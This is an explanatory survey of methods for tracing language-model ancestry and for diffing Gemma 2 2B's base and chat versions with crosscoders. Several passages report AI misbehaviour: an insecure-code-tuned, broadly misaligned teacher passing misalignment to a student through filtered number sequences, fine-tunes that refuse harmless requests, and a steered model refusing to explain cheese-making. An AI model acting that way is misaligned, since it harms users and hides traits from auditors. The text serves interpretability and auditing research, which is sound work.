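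Neighbour joining also puts every model at the tip of a branch, because in biology common ancestors are normally extinct. Mistral 7B is an ancestor of the chat models OpenChat 3.5 and Zephyr 7B Alpha, but the algorithm would draw all three as tips. Someone who already knows which model is the ancestor can correct the tree. Otherwise, it shows which models are close to each other but not which came first.

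*LLM DNA* compares models by the meaning of their whole answers. Each model answers 600 questions from six benchmarks, and a separate network turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Placed end to end, the lists make one very long vector, which a random projection shortens while roughly preserving the distances between models. The paper takes 83 pairs that Hugging Face lists as related and 83 random pairs, trains a classifier on four fifths of them and tests it on the rest. The best version scored 0.992 on AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a related pair above an unrelated one. PhyloLM with the same kind of classifier scored 0.788. Prompts made of random words worked about as well as real questions.

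This is a good result, but the test was fairly easy because the random pairs came mostly from different organisations, whose models tend to write differently anyway. The labels came from Hugging Face, so some apparent errors may be real relationships that nobody had recorded. Microsoft's Orca 2 13B and the chat model Vicuna 7B v1.1, for example, are missing from the site's model tree and are documented only as derivatives of an unspecified version of Llama. The method placed Orca near Llama's chat models and Vicuna near the base models, which suggests where each one started.

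The size of the distance is harder to interpret. Fine-tuning the Llama 3 8B chat model on ten maths problems moved it by 0.69, and fine-tuning it on 10,000 moved it by 0.80. A thousand times as much data added only 0.11, so the length of a branch in such a tree is a poor measure of the amount of training along it.

### Which model came first

All these distances are symmetric, so they can't show which of two models is the parent. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* infers the direction using the fact that fine-tuning raises the probability a model gives to its training examples. A child starts from its parent's weights, so it should inherit the parent's increases and add its own.

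The method, TRACE-Edge, needs these probabilities but not the weights. For each fine-tuning task, it measures how much more probable the task's examples are under model M than under a candidate parent F, as an average difference in log-probability per token. If F is the true parent, one task should show a large increase and the others almost none. The score is therefore the largest increase minus the second-largest increase or the size of the largest decrease, whichever is greater.

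Suppose that M descends from a base model through fine-tuning on maths and then on translation. With invented numbers, the candidates score as follows.

| Candidate parent of M | Maths | Translation | Summaries | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True parent, trained on maths | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Base model | +0.8 | +0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Sibling, trained on maths and then summaries | 0 | +0.5 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
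| M's own child, trained further on summaries | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The true parent gets the highest score, and M's child gets a negative score because M lacks something the child has. A standard algorithm then finds the tree with the highest total score, so that the parents chosen for different models are consistent with each other.

To test this, the researchers built 25 small trees of seven or nine models each. Given the actual training examples, TRACE-Edge identified the right parent for 74% of models. A method that compared only the models' most likely next tokens identified 62%. The researchers gave both methods the root of each tree. Guessing that every model came directly from the root was right 32% of the time. A simpler variant, TRACE-Set, reached 84%. It estimates the list of tasks in each model's history and looks for a parent whose list is one task shorter.

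With fresh examples from the same datasets, TRACE-Edge fell to 56% and TRACE-Set to 50%. On the trees that began with Llama 3.1 8B, TRACE-Edge was right only 23% of the time, worse than the guess, seemingly because the children had inherited their parents' familiarity with particular examples more than any general skill. When a model's ancestor had trained on a task, the training examples revealed it in 22 of 24 cases, and the fresh examples in 11.

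An auditor without the training data would face the harder version. TRACE-Edge also requires a complete list of the fine-tuning tasks and a complete set of models. These conditions are realistic for a company checking a contractor's work, but much less so for someone examining a stranger's model on Hugging Face.

### Trees from weights

Finding relatives is much easier with access to the weights. On the same 25 trees, linking the models with the most similar weights recovered every parent–child link, but not its direction. MoTHer, which Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen presented in 2025, adds the direction. According to *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, it links models based on the distance between their weights and uses the weights' kurtosis, a measure of how many extreme values they include, to decide which model in each pair is the parent. Kurtosis can identify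 the parent only if training shifts it in a predictable direction. MoTHer also requires models with the same number and size of layers, so it can't follow a lineage in which somebody removed layers.

Comparing weights number by number can also miss a relationship between models if a developer has disguised it. The developer could shuffle a model's neurons or rotate its activation space, then adjust the other weights so that the outputs stay identical. Spanner is designed to be unaffected by such changes. It first rewrites each layer as tables whose rows and columns are tokens. For an attention layer, one table represents which tokens attend to which, and another represents which output tokens each attended token promotes. Shuffles and rotations cancel out in these tables, and models of different sizes can be compared as long as their vocabularies overlap.

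Each layer's tables then form one direction in a very large space, and all of a model's layers together span a subspace. Spanner's distance D is the angle between two models' subspaces:

cos D = overlap / √(r₁ × r₂),

where r₁ and r₂ are the numbers of independent directions. D is 0 for identical models and π/2, or about 1.571, for models with nothing in common. For example, Ritch deleted four of the 28 layers of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open chat model from Alibaba. The 24 remaining directions all lie within the original subspace, so the overlap is 24 and cos D = 24 / √(24 × 28) = 0.926. That gives a D of 0.388, and Ritch measured the same value. (Spanner counts the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer separately, which doubles all the numbers and leaves the angle unchanged.)

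Shuffled and rotated copies had distances below 0.00001. The distance was 0.018 after 100 steps of fine-tuning, and the median for 59 published fine-tunes was 0.141. Compressing a model's weights to four bits each gave a distance of 0.258, even though compression isn't meant to teach the model anything. A larger distance therefore doesn't necessarily mean a larger change in features or behaviour.

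Successive training steps move a model in nearly perpendicular directions, so the squared distance between two checkpoints is roughly the sum of the squared lengths of the steps between them. Ritch checked this on the published checkpoints of Pythia-410M, which span its training. The squared distance from each checkpoint to the final model was almost proportional to the sum of the learning rates over the remaining steps (R² = 0.98). Squared distance could therefore serve as the branch length that likelihood methods need, at least for ordinary training.

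But D can't increase indefinitely. Ritch also compared two training runs of Pythia-410M that began with the same random weights and used nearly the same text. The distance between them was 0.38 after 512 steps, 1.46 after 4,000 and 1.55 at the end, when the two models looked almost unrelated.

### How many families Spanner recovers

Ritch tested Spanner on 117 models from 34 documented lineages. Spanner distinguished 82 of 83 parent–child pairs from unrelated pairs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. PhyloLM detected about two thirds of the parent–child pairs at the same false-alarm rate.

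Building the whole tree is harder. Ritch defined a family as a model together with all its documented descendants, and counted it as recovered if a single branch of the tree separated exactly those models from the rest. Neighbour joining recovered 35 of 49 families from Spanner's distances (95% confidence interval 30 to 42) and 20 from PhyloLM's (13 to 28). An algorithm that allows branches to form a network recovered 40 from Spanner's distances and 19 from PhyloLM's.

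Spanner's ordinary tree got fourteen families wrong, even though the models were well documented. The result may not carry over to models other than Qwen, because 87 of the 117 models were versions of it. Spanner was not clearly better than PhyloLM at ordering a direct line of descent. Given a grandparent, parent and child, the parent should be closer to each of the other two than they are to each other. Spanner got this right in 81% of cases and PhyloLM in 83%.

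Spanner doesn't show which model is the parent, so a user has to get the direction from release dates or from a method such as MoTHer. Ritch didn't test Spanner on models whose origin someone had tried to hide. Spanner's main practical advantage is that it is fast and cheap. Comparing 1,000 models of eight billion parameters with one another takes about 17 hours and $30 of computing, not counting downloads. Ritch estimates that AWM, which is more accurate on its own benchmark, would take 86 days and about $3,700.

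### An audit of 101 parent labels

Ritch then used Spanner to check 101 parent labels on Hugging Face. Two models were as far from their listed parents as unrelated models are from each other. One was labeled as a descendant of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, and the other as a descendant of the chat version of Llama 3.2 1B. The second label may still be correct, because the model's name suggests that it has half its parent's parameters, and pruning (removing parts of a network) can hide descent.

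Other models were close to the listed parent but much closer to a different one. For eight models from a project called FRPO, the listed parent was the chat model Qwen3-1.7B, at a distance of 0.287. Their distance to the corresponding base model was 0.003 to 0.004, and their weights differed from the base model's by about 0.1% and from the chat model's by 9.5%. Conversely, a pruned model's name and label both pointed to the Qwen base model, but its remaining weights matched the chat model's to within 0.1%.

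Ritch doesn't claim that these labels are definitely wrong. If they are, comparing each model with its listed parent would make the FRPO models seem to have lost whatever refusal features Qwen's chat training added, when they never had them. It would also make the pruned model seem to have gained those features during pruning.

Benchmarks for lineage methods have similar errors. AWM's benchmark lists one of Nvidia's reasoning models as a fine-tune of Qwen2.5-7B, but the model's documentation names a different parent with 1.5 billion parameters. Spanner gave the Nvidia model and Qwen2.5-7B a value of 1.567. Ritch counted this as a miss but believes the benchmark's label is wrong.

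### Descent and likeness

Ritch applied both Spanner and PhyloLM to a large set of models with known relationships. The table gives median distances. The two methods use different scales, so distances are best compared between rows.

| Relationship | Pairs | Weights (Spanner) | Outputs (PhyloLM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune and parent | 59 | 0.141 | 0.249 |
| Merged model and each parent | 32 | 0.146 | 0.219 |
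| Before and after continued pre-training | 9 | 1.441 | 0.430 |
| Before and after pruning and distillation | 2 | 1.565 | 0.441 |
| Distilled student and teacher | 4 (weights), 7 (outputs) | 1.568 | 0.987 |
| Unrelated models from the same lab | 3,807 | 1.568 | 0.779 |
| Unrelated models from different labs | 2,625 | 1.568 | 1.159 |

Unrelated models from the same lab write more alike than unrelated models from different labs (with distances of 0.779 and 1.159), presumably because labs reuse data and training methods. Their weights, however, are just as far apart. If two unrelated models from one lab both have a feature for refusing medical questions, the feature is probably convergent, but a tree built from outputs could make it look inherited. Unrelated models from different labs can also behave alike. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*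 (Tieman and Markou, 2026) cites studies in which models from different providers chose the same wrong answers more often than their error rates would predict.

The table also shows that a model can descend from another without having very similar weights. Continued pre-training, in which a developer trains an existing model on a large amount of further text, left a median distance of 1.441. Spanner could barely detect that these descendants had started from their parents' weights. So although a small distance is strong evidence of descent, a large distance is only weak evidence against it.

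The same problem explains the one parent–child pair that Spanner missed in the 117-model test. Meta made Llama 3.2 1B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B and then training the smaller network at length to imitate larger models. Spanner scores the pair at 1.565, so a tree built from weights alone would place the smaller model at the root of a new family. Any feature inherited from its parent would then look like a separate gain.

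### Merging and distillation

A merged model has at least two parents, but a tree allows each model only one. Ritch averaged the weights of Qwen3-1.7B and its base model, which are 0.287 apart, and the result was about 0.145 from each. Spanner's trees use squared distances as branch lengths, and the squares are 0.082 between the two parents and 0.021 from each parent to the merged model. No tree can fit these squared distances, because the distance between the parents in a tree can't exceed the sum of their distances to the merged model, which is only 0.042 here.

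When a model was merged from two parents, neighbour joining still returns a tree, which will misplace at least one of the models. A phylogenetic network can represent both parents, but it doesn't show which of them supplied a particular feature. To find out, researchers have to look for the feature in each parent. If only one has it, the merged model probably inherited it from that one. If both have it, the feature may not have come from either one alone, because the merged weights mix the two versions.

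Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student descends from the model it started as, and the median distance between the two in Ritch's sample is 0.478. No weights pass from teacher to student, so the student's weights show no relation to the teacher's, even though the teacher may be the source of the behaviour an auditor is looking for.

Ritch recommends using Spanner together with an output-based method such as PhyloLM to detect distillation, but there is little evidence so far that this works. PhyloLM's median distance between student and teacher was 0.987, while the distance between the teacher and the student's starting model was 0.796. By this measure, distillation had not brought the students closer to their teachers. With only seven pairs and confidence intervals from about 0.4 to 1.7, the sample is too small to settle whether the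 method works. PhyloLM's maths prompts may also fail to elicit what the students learned.

### Subliminal learning

Distillation can even transmit traits that the training data doesn't appear to contain. For example, number sequences passed a love of owls from one Qwen model to the next. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues used a similar design with GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI chat model. They instructed the teacher to love owls, then trained the student on only the teacher's purely numerical outputs. The student named owls as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for the original model.

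The same thing happened with a harmful trait. The teacher had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code, and numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, were removed from its outputs. The student gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of ordinary questions. The original model gave none, and students of harmless teachers gave them less than 1% of the time.

The effect depended on whether the teacher and student had a common origin. The trait did not reliably pass from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher to a student from the unrelated Qwen family. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly have the same initial weights, could pass traits to each other.

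A short calculation shows why it matters whether teacher and student start from the same weights. Suppose they do, and that training has changed the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On any set of inputs, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J is the matrix that describes how the outputs respond to each weight. One step of training the student to reduce the squared difference changes its weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the learning rate. The inner product of this change with Δ is η‖JΔ‖², which can't be negative, so the student moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the inputs are about. If the student starts from different weights, most of the difference in outputs doesn't come from Δ, and the argument no longer holds.

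Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this with a small network for recognising handwritten digits. They gave the network some extra outputs with no assigned meaning, trained a teacher on digits, and then trained a student to match only the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. The student classified more than half of the test digits correctly, although it had not been trained on any digits or labels. A student whose initial weights differed from the teacher's did not learn to classify digits.

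A family tree built from weights can help identify where subliminal transfer is possible, but it can't show that the transfer took place, and it may miss some pairs at risk. For example, if GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o share only their initial weights, Spanner would probably put them about as far apart as the two Pythia runs. To trace a trait that spread this way, an auditor needs a record of which models generated the training data as well as which model supplied the weights.

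## Gemma 2 2B before and after chat tuning

Google published both the Gemma 2 2B base model and the chat model it trained from that base, so researchers can compare the chat model directly with its parent. If chat tuning added a refusal feature, that feature should appear in the chat model's activations but not in the base model's.

Deciding whether a feature is present is the hard part. In 2024, a tool called the crosscoder seemed to sort features automatically into inherited, gained and lost. A year later, a closer study of Gemma found that most of the apparent gains were side effects of how the crosscoder learns.

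### How a crosscoder works

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for two models. It works in four steps.

1. Both models read the same text. For each token, researchers record one activation from each model, at the same layer.
2. The encoder reads both activations and computes a single strength, f, for each latent. Both models share this strength.
3. The decoder has two directions for each latent, u for the base model and v for the chat model. It adds up f × u over all latents to rebuild the base activation, and f × v to rebuild the chat activation. (It also adds a constant for each model.)
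4. Training adjusts the encoder and both sets of directions to minimise the loss

L = ‖base error‖² + ‖chat error‖² + λ Σ f (‖u‖ + ‖v‖).

Each error is the difference between the real activation and the rebuilt one, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The last term is the L1 penalty, which pushes the crosscoder to use few latents, as in an ordinary sparse autoencoder. Here, though, the penalty on each latent increases with its length in both models.

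Since the two models share f, a latent can differ between them only in its directions. If a concept helps to rebuild only the chat activation, u is useless and the penalty shrinks it to nothing. Researchers therefore compare the two lengths, using the relative decoder norm:

r = ½ × (1 + (‖v‖ − ‖u‖) / max(‖u‖, ‖v‖)).

This is 0.5 if the lengths are equal, 1 if u has no length and 0 if v has none. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, call a latent base-only if r is below 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if it is above 0.9. The chat-only band includes any latent whose base direction is less than a fifth as long as its chat direction, so even a perfectly measured chat-only latent may be faintly present in the base model.

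### From Claude 3 Sonnet to Gemma

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024). They trained one with a million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups by relative decoder norm. Nearly all were shared, and each model had between four and five thousand of its own. Fine-tuning seemed to have added the features found only in Claude 3 Sonnet and removed those found only in the base model.

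Lindsey and colleagues presented the work as preliminary, and they couldn't readily interpret most of the latents specific to one model. A few thousand of the shared latents had directions in the base and chat models that barely matched or even pointed opposite ways. The researchers suspected that the chat model was using these old concepts in new ways.

The sharp division into three groups also depends on the loss, whose penalty adds the lengths of u and v separately instead of using the length of the two directions joined into one vector. If both directions have length 1, the separate penalty is 2 per unit of the latent's strength, and dropping the base direction reduces it by 1. The joint penalty is √2, or about 1.41, and dropping the base direction reduces it by only 0.41. The separate penalty therefore favors assigning a latent to one model much more strongly. In a later Anthropic note,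 *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report that the joint penalty produces no exclusive latents.

In the same month as the Claude experiment, other researchers published an open replication on Gemma 2 2B. Minder and colleagues later sorted its crosscoder's 16,384 latents into 14,652 shared, 265 chat-only, 98 base-only and 1,369 that fell between these categories.

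Minder and colleagues then trained their own, much larger crosscoder on the same pair of models. They used activations from layer 13 of 26 on a mixture of web pages and chatbot conversations. The crosscoder had 73,728 latents, 32 for each dimension of the activation, and about 100 were active on an average token. They classified 3,176 latents as chat-only by relative decoder norm. Many of these were hard to interpret too, and based on the loss, they proposed two ways a concept from the base model could end up with a chat-only latent.

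### Complete shrinkage

Suppose a concept points in the same direction in both models, but chat tuning has raised its strength from 0.5 to 2 wherever it appears. Let λ be 1.

The crosscoder can rebuild the concept at a different strength in each model. If the true strength in a model is s and the crosscoder rebuilds t, the loss is (s − t)² + λt, which is lowest at t = s − λ/2, or at t = 0 if s is no larger than λ/2.

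The best choice is t = 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 in the chat model and zero in the base model. Rebuilding the concept in full in the base model would add a penalty of 0.5, while leaving it out adds an error of only 0.5² = 0.25. The base direction therefore vanishes, and the relative decoder norm is 1. An accurate measurement would have given ½ × (1 + 1.5/2) = 0.875, which is outside the chat-only band.

Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage. The concept is still present in the base model, but it is in the reconstruction error instead of the reconstructed activation, so someone who looks only at the dictionary won't see it. The crosscoder therefore records an inherited feature that was amplified as a new one.

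### Latent decoupling

A concept can also be misclassified when it is equally strong in both models. Suppose its strength is 3 and its direction has length 1 in each model. One shared latent would add λ × 3 × (1 + 1) = 6λ to the loss. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent with the same direction would add 3λ each, which is also 6λ in total. Both options reconstruct the activations equally well, so the loss does not favor the shared latent.

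The problem gets worse if chat tuning has changed when the concept is active. Suppose that, out of ten texts, the concept is active in both models on six, only in the chat model on two, and only in the base model on two. The most informative dictionary would have a latent for each of these three cases, but two latents can represent the same activations.

| Dictionary | L1 penalty over ten texts | Active latents, added up over ten texts |
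|---|---|---|
| One shared, one chat-only and one base-only latent | 48λ | 10 |
| One chat-only and one base-only latent | 48λ | 16 |

The two dictionaries have the same penalty, but the second uses one fewer entry, which the crosscoder can use for something else. The second dictionary's chat-only latent is active on eight texts. A researcher who read this latent as a concept gained in chat tuning would be wrong about six of them, because the base model represents the same concept in those texts with its own latent. Minder and colleagues call this latent decoupling.

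They looked for such twins in the Gemma crosscoder and found 109 pairs, each with one chat-only and one base-only latent, whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. That is few next to 3,176, but the search could find only one-to-one matches. It would miss a concept that the crosscoder reconstructs in the base model from several latents.

In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents were mainly active on different text, and some pairs almost never overlapped. Two latents describe those pairs fairly well, since both models represent the concept in the same way but use it on different text. Counting the concept as gained by one model and lost by the other would still be a mistake.

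### Latent Scaling

To find out how many chat-only latents had these problems, Minder and colleagues developed a test called Latent Scaling. They take a latent's chat direction v and its strengths f across many tokens, and ask what multiple of f × v best fits some target y. The multiple is the β that minimises

Σ ‖β f v − y‖²,

where the sum runs over tokens. It has a simple solution, β = Σ f (v · y) / (‖v‖² Σ f²), so the test doesn't require training another network.

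They compute β for two kinds of target, once in each model, and divide the base value by the chat value.

The error ratio uses the part of the activation that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct when the latent is left out, and it detects complete shrinkage. In the example above, f × v has length 1.5, the base error still contains 0.5 of the concept, and the chat error contains 2. The two values of β are therefore 0.5/1.5 and 2/1.5. Their ratio is 0.25, the concept's true relative strength in the base model, which the relative decoder norm did not show.

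The reconstruction ratio uses the rebuilt activation and detects latent decoupling. In the example with ten texts, the chat-only latent is active on eight, and the base reconstruction contains the concept on six of those. If we ignore shrinkage, β is 6/8 in the base model and 1 in the chat model, which gives a ratio of 0.75. Researchers need both tests because the error ratio would be zero here. The base-only twin leaves nothing unexplained.

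Minder and colleagues count a latent as truly chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The second cut-off is looser because latents' directions overlap, so even a latent unrelated to the base model will explain a little of the base model's reconstruction. These cut-offs are reasonable but somewhat arbitrary, and the number of latents counted as chat-specific depends on them.

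Most of the 3,176 chat-only latents failed. Their reconstruction ratios overlapped heavily with those of shared latents, and some error ratios reached about 0.5. The crosscoder from the open replication had the same faults, with even higher error ratios. Crosscoders for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B had them too, so the problem is probably not specific to Gemma or to one training run.

### Limiting the number of latents instead of their strength

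Both faults come from a penalty on strength and length. Minder and colleagues replaced it with BatchTopK, which limits how many latents can be active. For a batch of n tokens, the crosscoder ranks every latent on every token by f × (‖u‖ + ‖v‖), keeps the n × k highest values and sets the rest to zero. With k = 100 and a batch of 1,000 tokens, it keeps 100,000 values. A token can have more than 100 active latents if others have fewer.

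Once BatchTopK keeps a latent, it doesn't penalise a longer base direction. In the shrinkage example, the crosscoder would therefore reconstruct all 0.5 of the concept in the base model to reduce the error. In the decoupling example, the dictionary with a shared latent uses ten of the allowed activations and the other uses sixteen, so BatchTopK favours the dictionary with the shared latent, which is more informative, even though it needs an extra entry.

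The two crosscoders had the same average number of active latents. The BatchTopK version reconstructed the activations slightly better, explaining 87.6% of the variance on held-out text compared with 84.4% for the other, but the two sorted the latents very differently.

| Group | Relative decoder norm | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 0 to 0.1 | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 0.4 to 0.6 | 53,569 | 62,373 |
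| Chat-only | 0.9 to 1 | 3,176 | 134 |

Nearly all of the 134 chat-only latents passed Latent Scaling. The other 3,042 in the L1 crosscoder were not necessarily false, since the two dictionaries don't match entry by entry. Minder and colleagues also tested the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative decoder norms, and more of them passed than in the L1 group at every cut-off used, so some genuinely chat-specific latents lie outside the chat-only band. BatchTopK can also miss real gains, because it favours latents that help to rebuild both activations. Neither 134 nor 3,176 is a count of the features that chat tuning added.

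The number of base-only latents falls even more steeply, from 1,437 to five. If the BatchTopK crosscoder is accurate, chat tuning removed hardly any features from this layer, and most of the apparent losses were artefacts too. However, Minder and colleagues didn't examine the base-only latents closely. A latent can also keep its full length in the chat model even if later layers no longer use it.

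Many latents that count as shared by their length may still have changed direction between the base and chat models. In the L1 crosscoder, 90% of shared latents had base and chat directions with a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with 61% in the BatchTopK crosscoder.

BatchTopK has since become a common choice. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) uses it when adapting crosscoders to narrow fine-tuning, and *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses it when applying them to models without a common parent.

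### Turning base activations into chat activations

Latent Scaling tests whether a latent helps to describe the base model, not whether it affects the chat model's behaviour. Minder and colleagues tested the effect on behaviour with a patching experiment on 512 conversations.

They took the base model's activation at layer 13, added the chat contributions f × v of a chosen set of latents, and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then compared the hybrid's predictions for the next token with those of the ordinary chat model. Their measure was the KL divergence,

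KL = Σ p log(p / q),

where p is the probability that the hybrid gives to a token, q is the probability that the chat model gives to it, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. It is zero if the predictions are identical. If adding a set of latents reduces it a lot, those latents carry much of what distinguishes the chat model at that layer.

With no latents added, the divergence was more than three times as large over the second through tenth tokens of a response as over the whole response. This makes sense, since the opening words often determine whether the model will answer, refuse or ask for clarification. Using this nine-token range allows a fair comparison with another experiment. Replacing the contributions of all latents reduced the divergence by 59% over whole responses and by 78% over those nine tokens. The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders did almost equally well.

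The difference appeared when the researchers tried to pick out the important latents. They took 3,176 latents from each crosscoder, ranked them by relative decoder norm and patched in either the top or bottom half.

- In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the top half reduced the early divergence by 50% and the bottom half by 6%.
- In the L1 crosscoder, the two halves did equally well over whole responses, and the bottom half did better on the early tokens.
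- When they ranked the L1 latents by Latent Scaling instead, the top half did nearly as well on the early tokens as the top half from BatchTopK.

The L1 crosscoder had learned many of the right latents, but its relative decoder norms didn't identify them. An auditor who already has an L1 crosscoder could therefore apply Latent Scaling to it instead of training a new one. The 50% figure supports the ranking as a whole, but it is weaker evidence about the 134 chat-only latents, because the top half contains 1,588 latents and most are outside the chat-only band.

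The crosscoder also misses a lot of the information in the chat activation. Minder and colleagues patched in the error, which is the part of the activation that the crosscoder failed to rebuild. Over whole responses, this reduced the divergence slightly more than patching in the rebuilt part did. (The two reductions can add up to more than 100% because the later layers are nonlinear.) On early tokens, the error reduced the divergence much less than the rebuilt part did. A chat feature that matters only later in an answer, such as one that adds a warning at the end, might therefore have no latent in the dictionary.

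In a follow-up post, *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, some of the same researchers used a simpler method: they subtracted the base activation from the chat activation and trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the difference. Its reconstruction recovered 88% of the divergence, compared with about 60% for the crosscoder, while the reconstruction error recovered only 30%. A version with only 2,304 latents recovered 82%. After these results, the researchers doubted that crosscoders should be the default tool for comparing models.

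The simpler tool also has a drawback for studying inheritance, because an autoencoder that receives only the difference can't distinguish an amplified feature from a new one. The difference is 1.5 whether a concept's strength rises from 0.5 to 2 or a new concept appears with strength 1.5.

### What the chat-specific latents respond to

The chat-only latents from the BatchTopK crosscoder were much easier to interpret than most of those from the L1 crosscoder. For each latent, Minder and colleagues read text samples that activated it at different levels, from barely to almost fully. They then guessed what it represented and wrote new prompts to test the guess. Several latents concerned refusal, and these latents responded to different reasons for refusing. The table gives the highest activation of four of them on each of four prompts.

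| What the latent responds to | Asking how to make a bomb | Asking why men are evil | Expressing dislike of French people | Asking whether sex should be painful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for harmful instructions | 76 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stereotypes about race and gender | 0 | 54 | 48 | 0 |
| Harmful content in the user's message | 77 | 15 | 20 | 0 |
| Sensitive content in general | 65 | 55 | 44 | 42 |

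A fifth latent became active after the model had refused. It responded to a refusal to insult Swiss people and, less strongly, to an absurd refusal to say where Paris is. So it seems to detect that a refusal has occurred, whether or not it was warranted.

Other latents were related to honesty and the model's view of itself. One was active when the user stated something false. Another was active on questions about personal experiences and emotions, such as "When were you scared?", and most strongly on questions about Gemma itself. A third was active on requests for information the model couldn't have, such as the current price of gold, but not on a question about what determines that price.

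A single character with the states present and absent therefore represents refusal poorly. The latents for bombs and for stereotypes could have different histories, and a later fine-tune might weaken one without affecting the other. A researcher reconstructing gains and losses would need a separate character for each latent.

These latents also differ in how chat-specific they are. All have error ratios near or below zero, but their reconstruction ratios are 0.06 for the latent that detects a past refusal, 0.22 for harmful requests, 0.25 for stereotypes, 0.33 for false statements and 0.43 for personal questions. The personal-question ratio is among the highest of all 134 latents and not far below the limit of 0.5. It means that, on the same text, the base model's reconstruction contains 43% as much of that latent's direction as the chat model's does. Overlap with other latents may explain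 this, but the personal-question latent is a much weaker candidate for a feature gained in chat tuning than the past-refusal one.

Minder and colleagues then steered the chat model with two of the latents, changing only the activations on the harmless prompt "How do I make cheese?" With the harmful-request latent at its highest observed strength, the model responded that it couldn't provide instructions for making cheese at home, citing the need for specific knowledge and safety precautions. With the stereotype latent at five times its highest strength, it output a warning against harmful stereotypes. Both responses still went on to discuss cheese-making.

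The two excuses fit the two interpretations well, and coincidence is unlikely. But the evidence comes from one prompt, and the second latent needed an unnaturally high strength. The model's recovery also suggests that neither latent is enough to sustain a refusal. Since the researchers steered only the chat model, the experiment doesn't show whether the base model would respond to the same directions.

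### Chat template tokens

Chat models receive conversations in a fixed format, the chat template, with special tokens that mark where each turn begins and ends. About 40% of the chat-only latents were active mainly on these template tokens, and 67% of all chat-only latents had at least a third of their activations there. The latent that detects a past refusal had 97% of its activations on template tokens.

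This pattern also appears without the dictionary. In another patching experiment, Minder and colleagues used no latents and instead gave the chat model's later layers its own activations at the template tokens and the base model's activations everywhere else. This brought the predictions about as close to the chat model's as patching in the most chat-specific half of the latents had, or slightly closer. A large share of what chat tuning changed at layer 13 is therefore at a few tokens that carry no content of their own.

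Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, found something similar in later fine-tunes. As a model writes, it uses keys and values that it computed and stored for each earlier token. They fine-tuned three small chat models from the Qwen and Llama families on twelve narrow tasks, then had each original model write answers using the fine-tuned version's stored keys and values. This was enough to transfer many habits, such as answering in German or refusing harmless requests, even though the original models' weights hadn't changed. Most skills, such as turning text into structured records, didn't transfer.

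When Loos and Eberle moved the stored values over one token at a time, most of the effect came from a few positions, mainly in the system prompt and the template. These tokens were the same in every training example. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning can store a behaviour at positions the model always sees, where it influences all later output. They also suggest that the parent could already produce the behaviours that transferred. If so, the fine-tuned model gained a new trigger but inherited most of the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

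The result may not fully apply to Gemma. Loos and Eberle started from chat models and mostly trained small add-ons to the weights, and their fine-tunes seemed to depend less on the stored values when training was more intensive. Google's chat tuning was presumably a far larger change.

Template tokens also complicate the comparison between Gemma's two versions. The base model probably saw few or none of them in pre-training, so it may not have learned to collect information about the conversation at those tokens. A latent active at the end of a user's turn in the chat model may have a counterpart in the base model that would appear if the same conversation were formatted as ordinary dialogue. The open replication didn't use Gemma's template, and only 1.6% of its latents were chat-only, compared with 4.3% in Minder and colleagues' L1 crosscoder. They think the template may explain part of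 this gap, along with the smaller dictionary. The number of apparent gains may therefore depend on how researchers format the text.

### New features and old features in new contexts

BatchTopK and Latent Scaling remove many false gains, but Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they still can't distinguish a feature that chat tuning created from one that already existed and now fires in different contexts.

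The example with ten texts shows why. The concept exists in both models, and chat tuning has changed only when it is active. A perfect BatchTopK crosscoder would learn three latents, including a chat-only latent for the two texts on which only the chat model uses the concept. The base activation doesn't contain the concept on those two texts, so the chat-only latent's error and reconstruction ratios would both be zero. It would pass as truly chat-specific even though the base model uses the same concept on the other eight texts.

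The ambiguity arises because a crosscoder gives each latent one activation strength for both models, so it treats two features as the same only if they are active on the same text. It can represent a feature whose direction has changed, but it has to split a feature that becomes active on different text. Similarly, biologists who identified bones only by their use would count a gill arch that became part of a jaw as one loss and one gain.

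Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data. They generated activations for two simulated models from a shared pool of features, with none exclusive to either model, and varied how often each feature was active in both models at once. The crosscoder still represented features that were rarely active in both at once as exclusive latents, in similar numbers for each model. The Claude comparison had also produced about as many base-only as chat-only latents, and the interpretable ones in each group tended to concern similar things. The researchers think changes in when features are active could explain at least part of this symmetry. Gemma's counts were less even, so these changes may explain less of the Gemma result.

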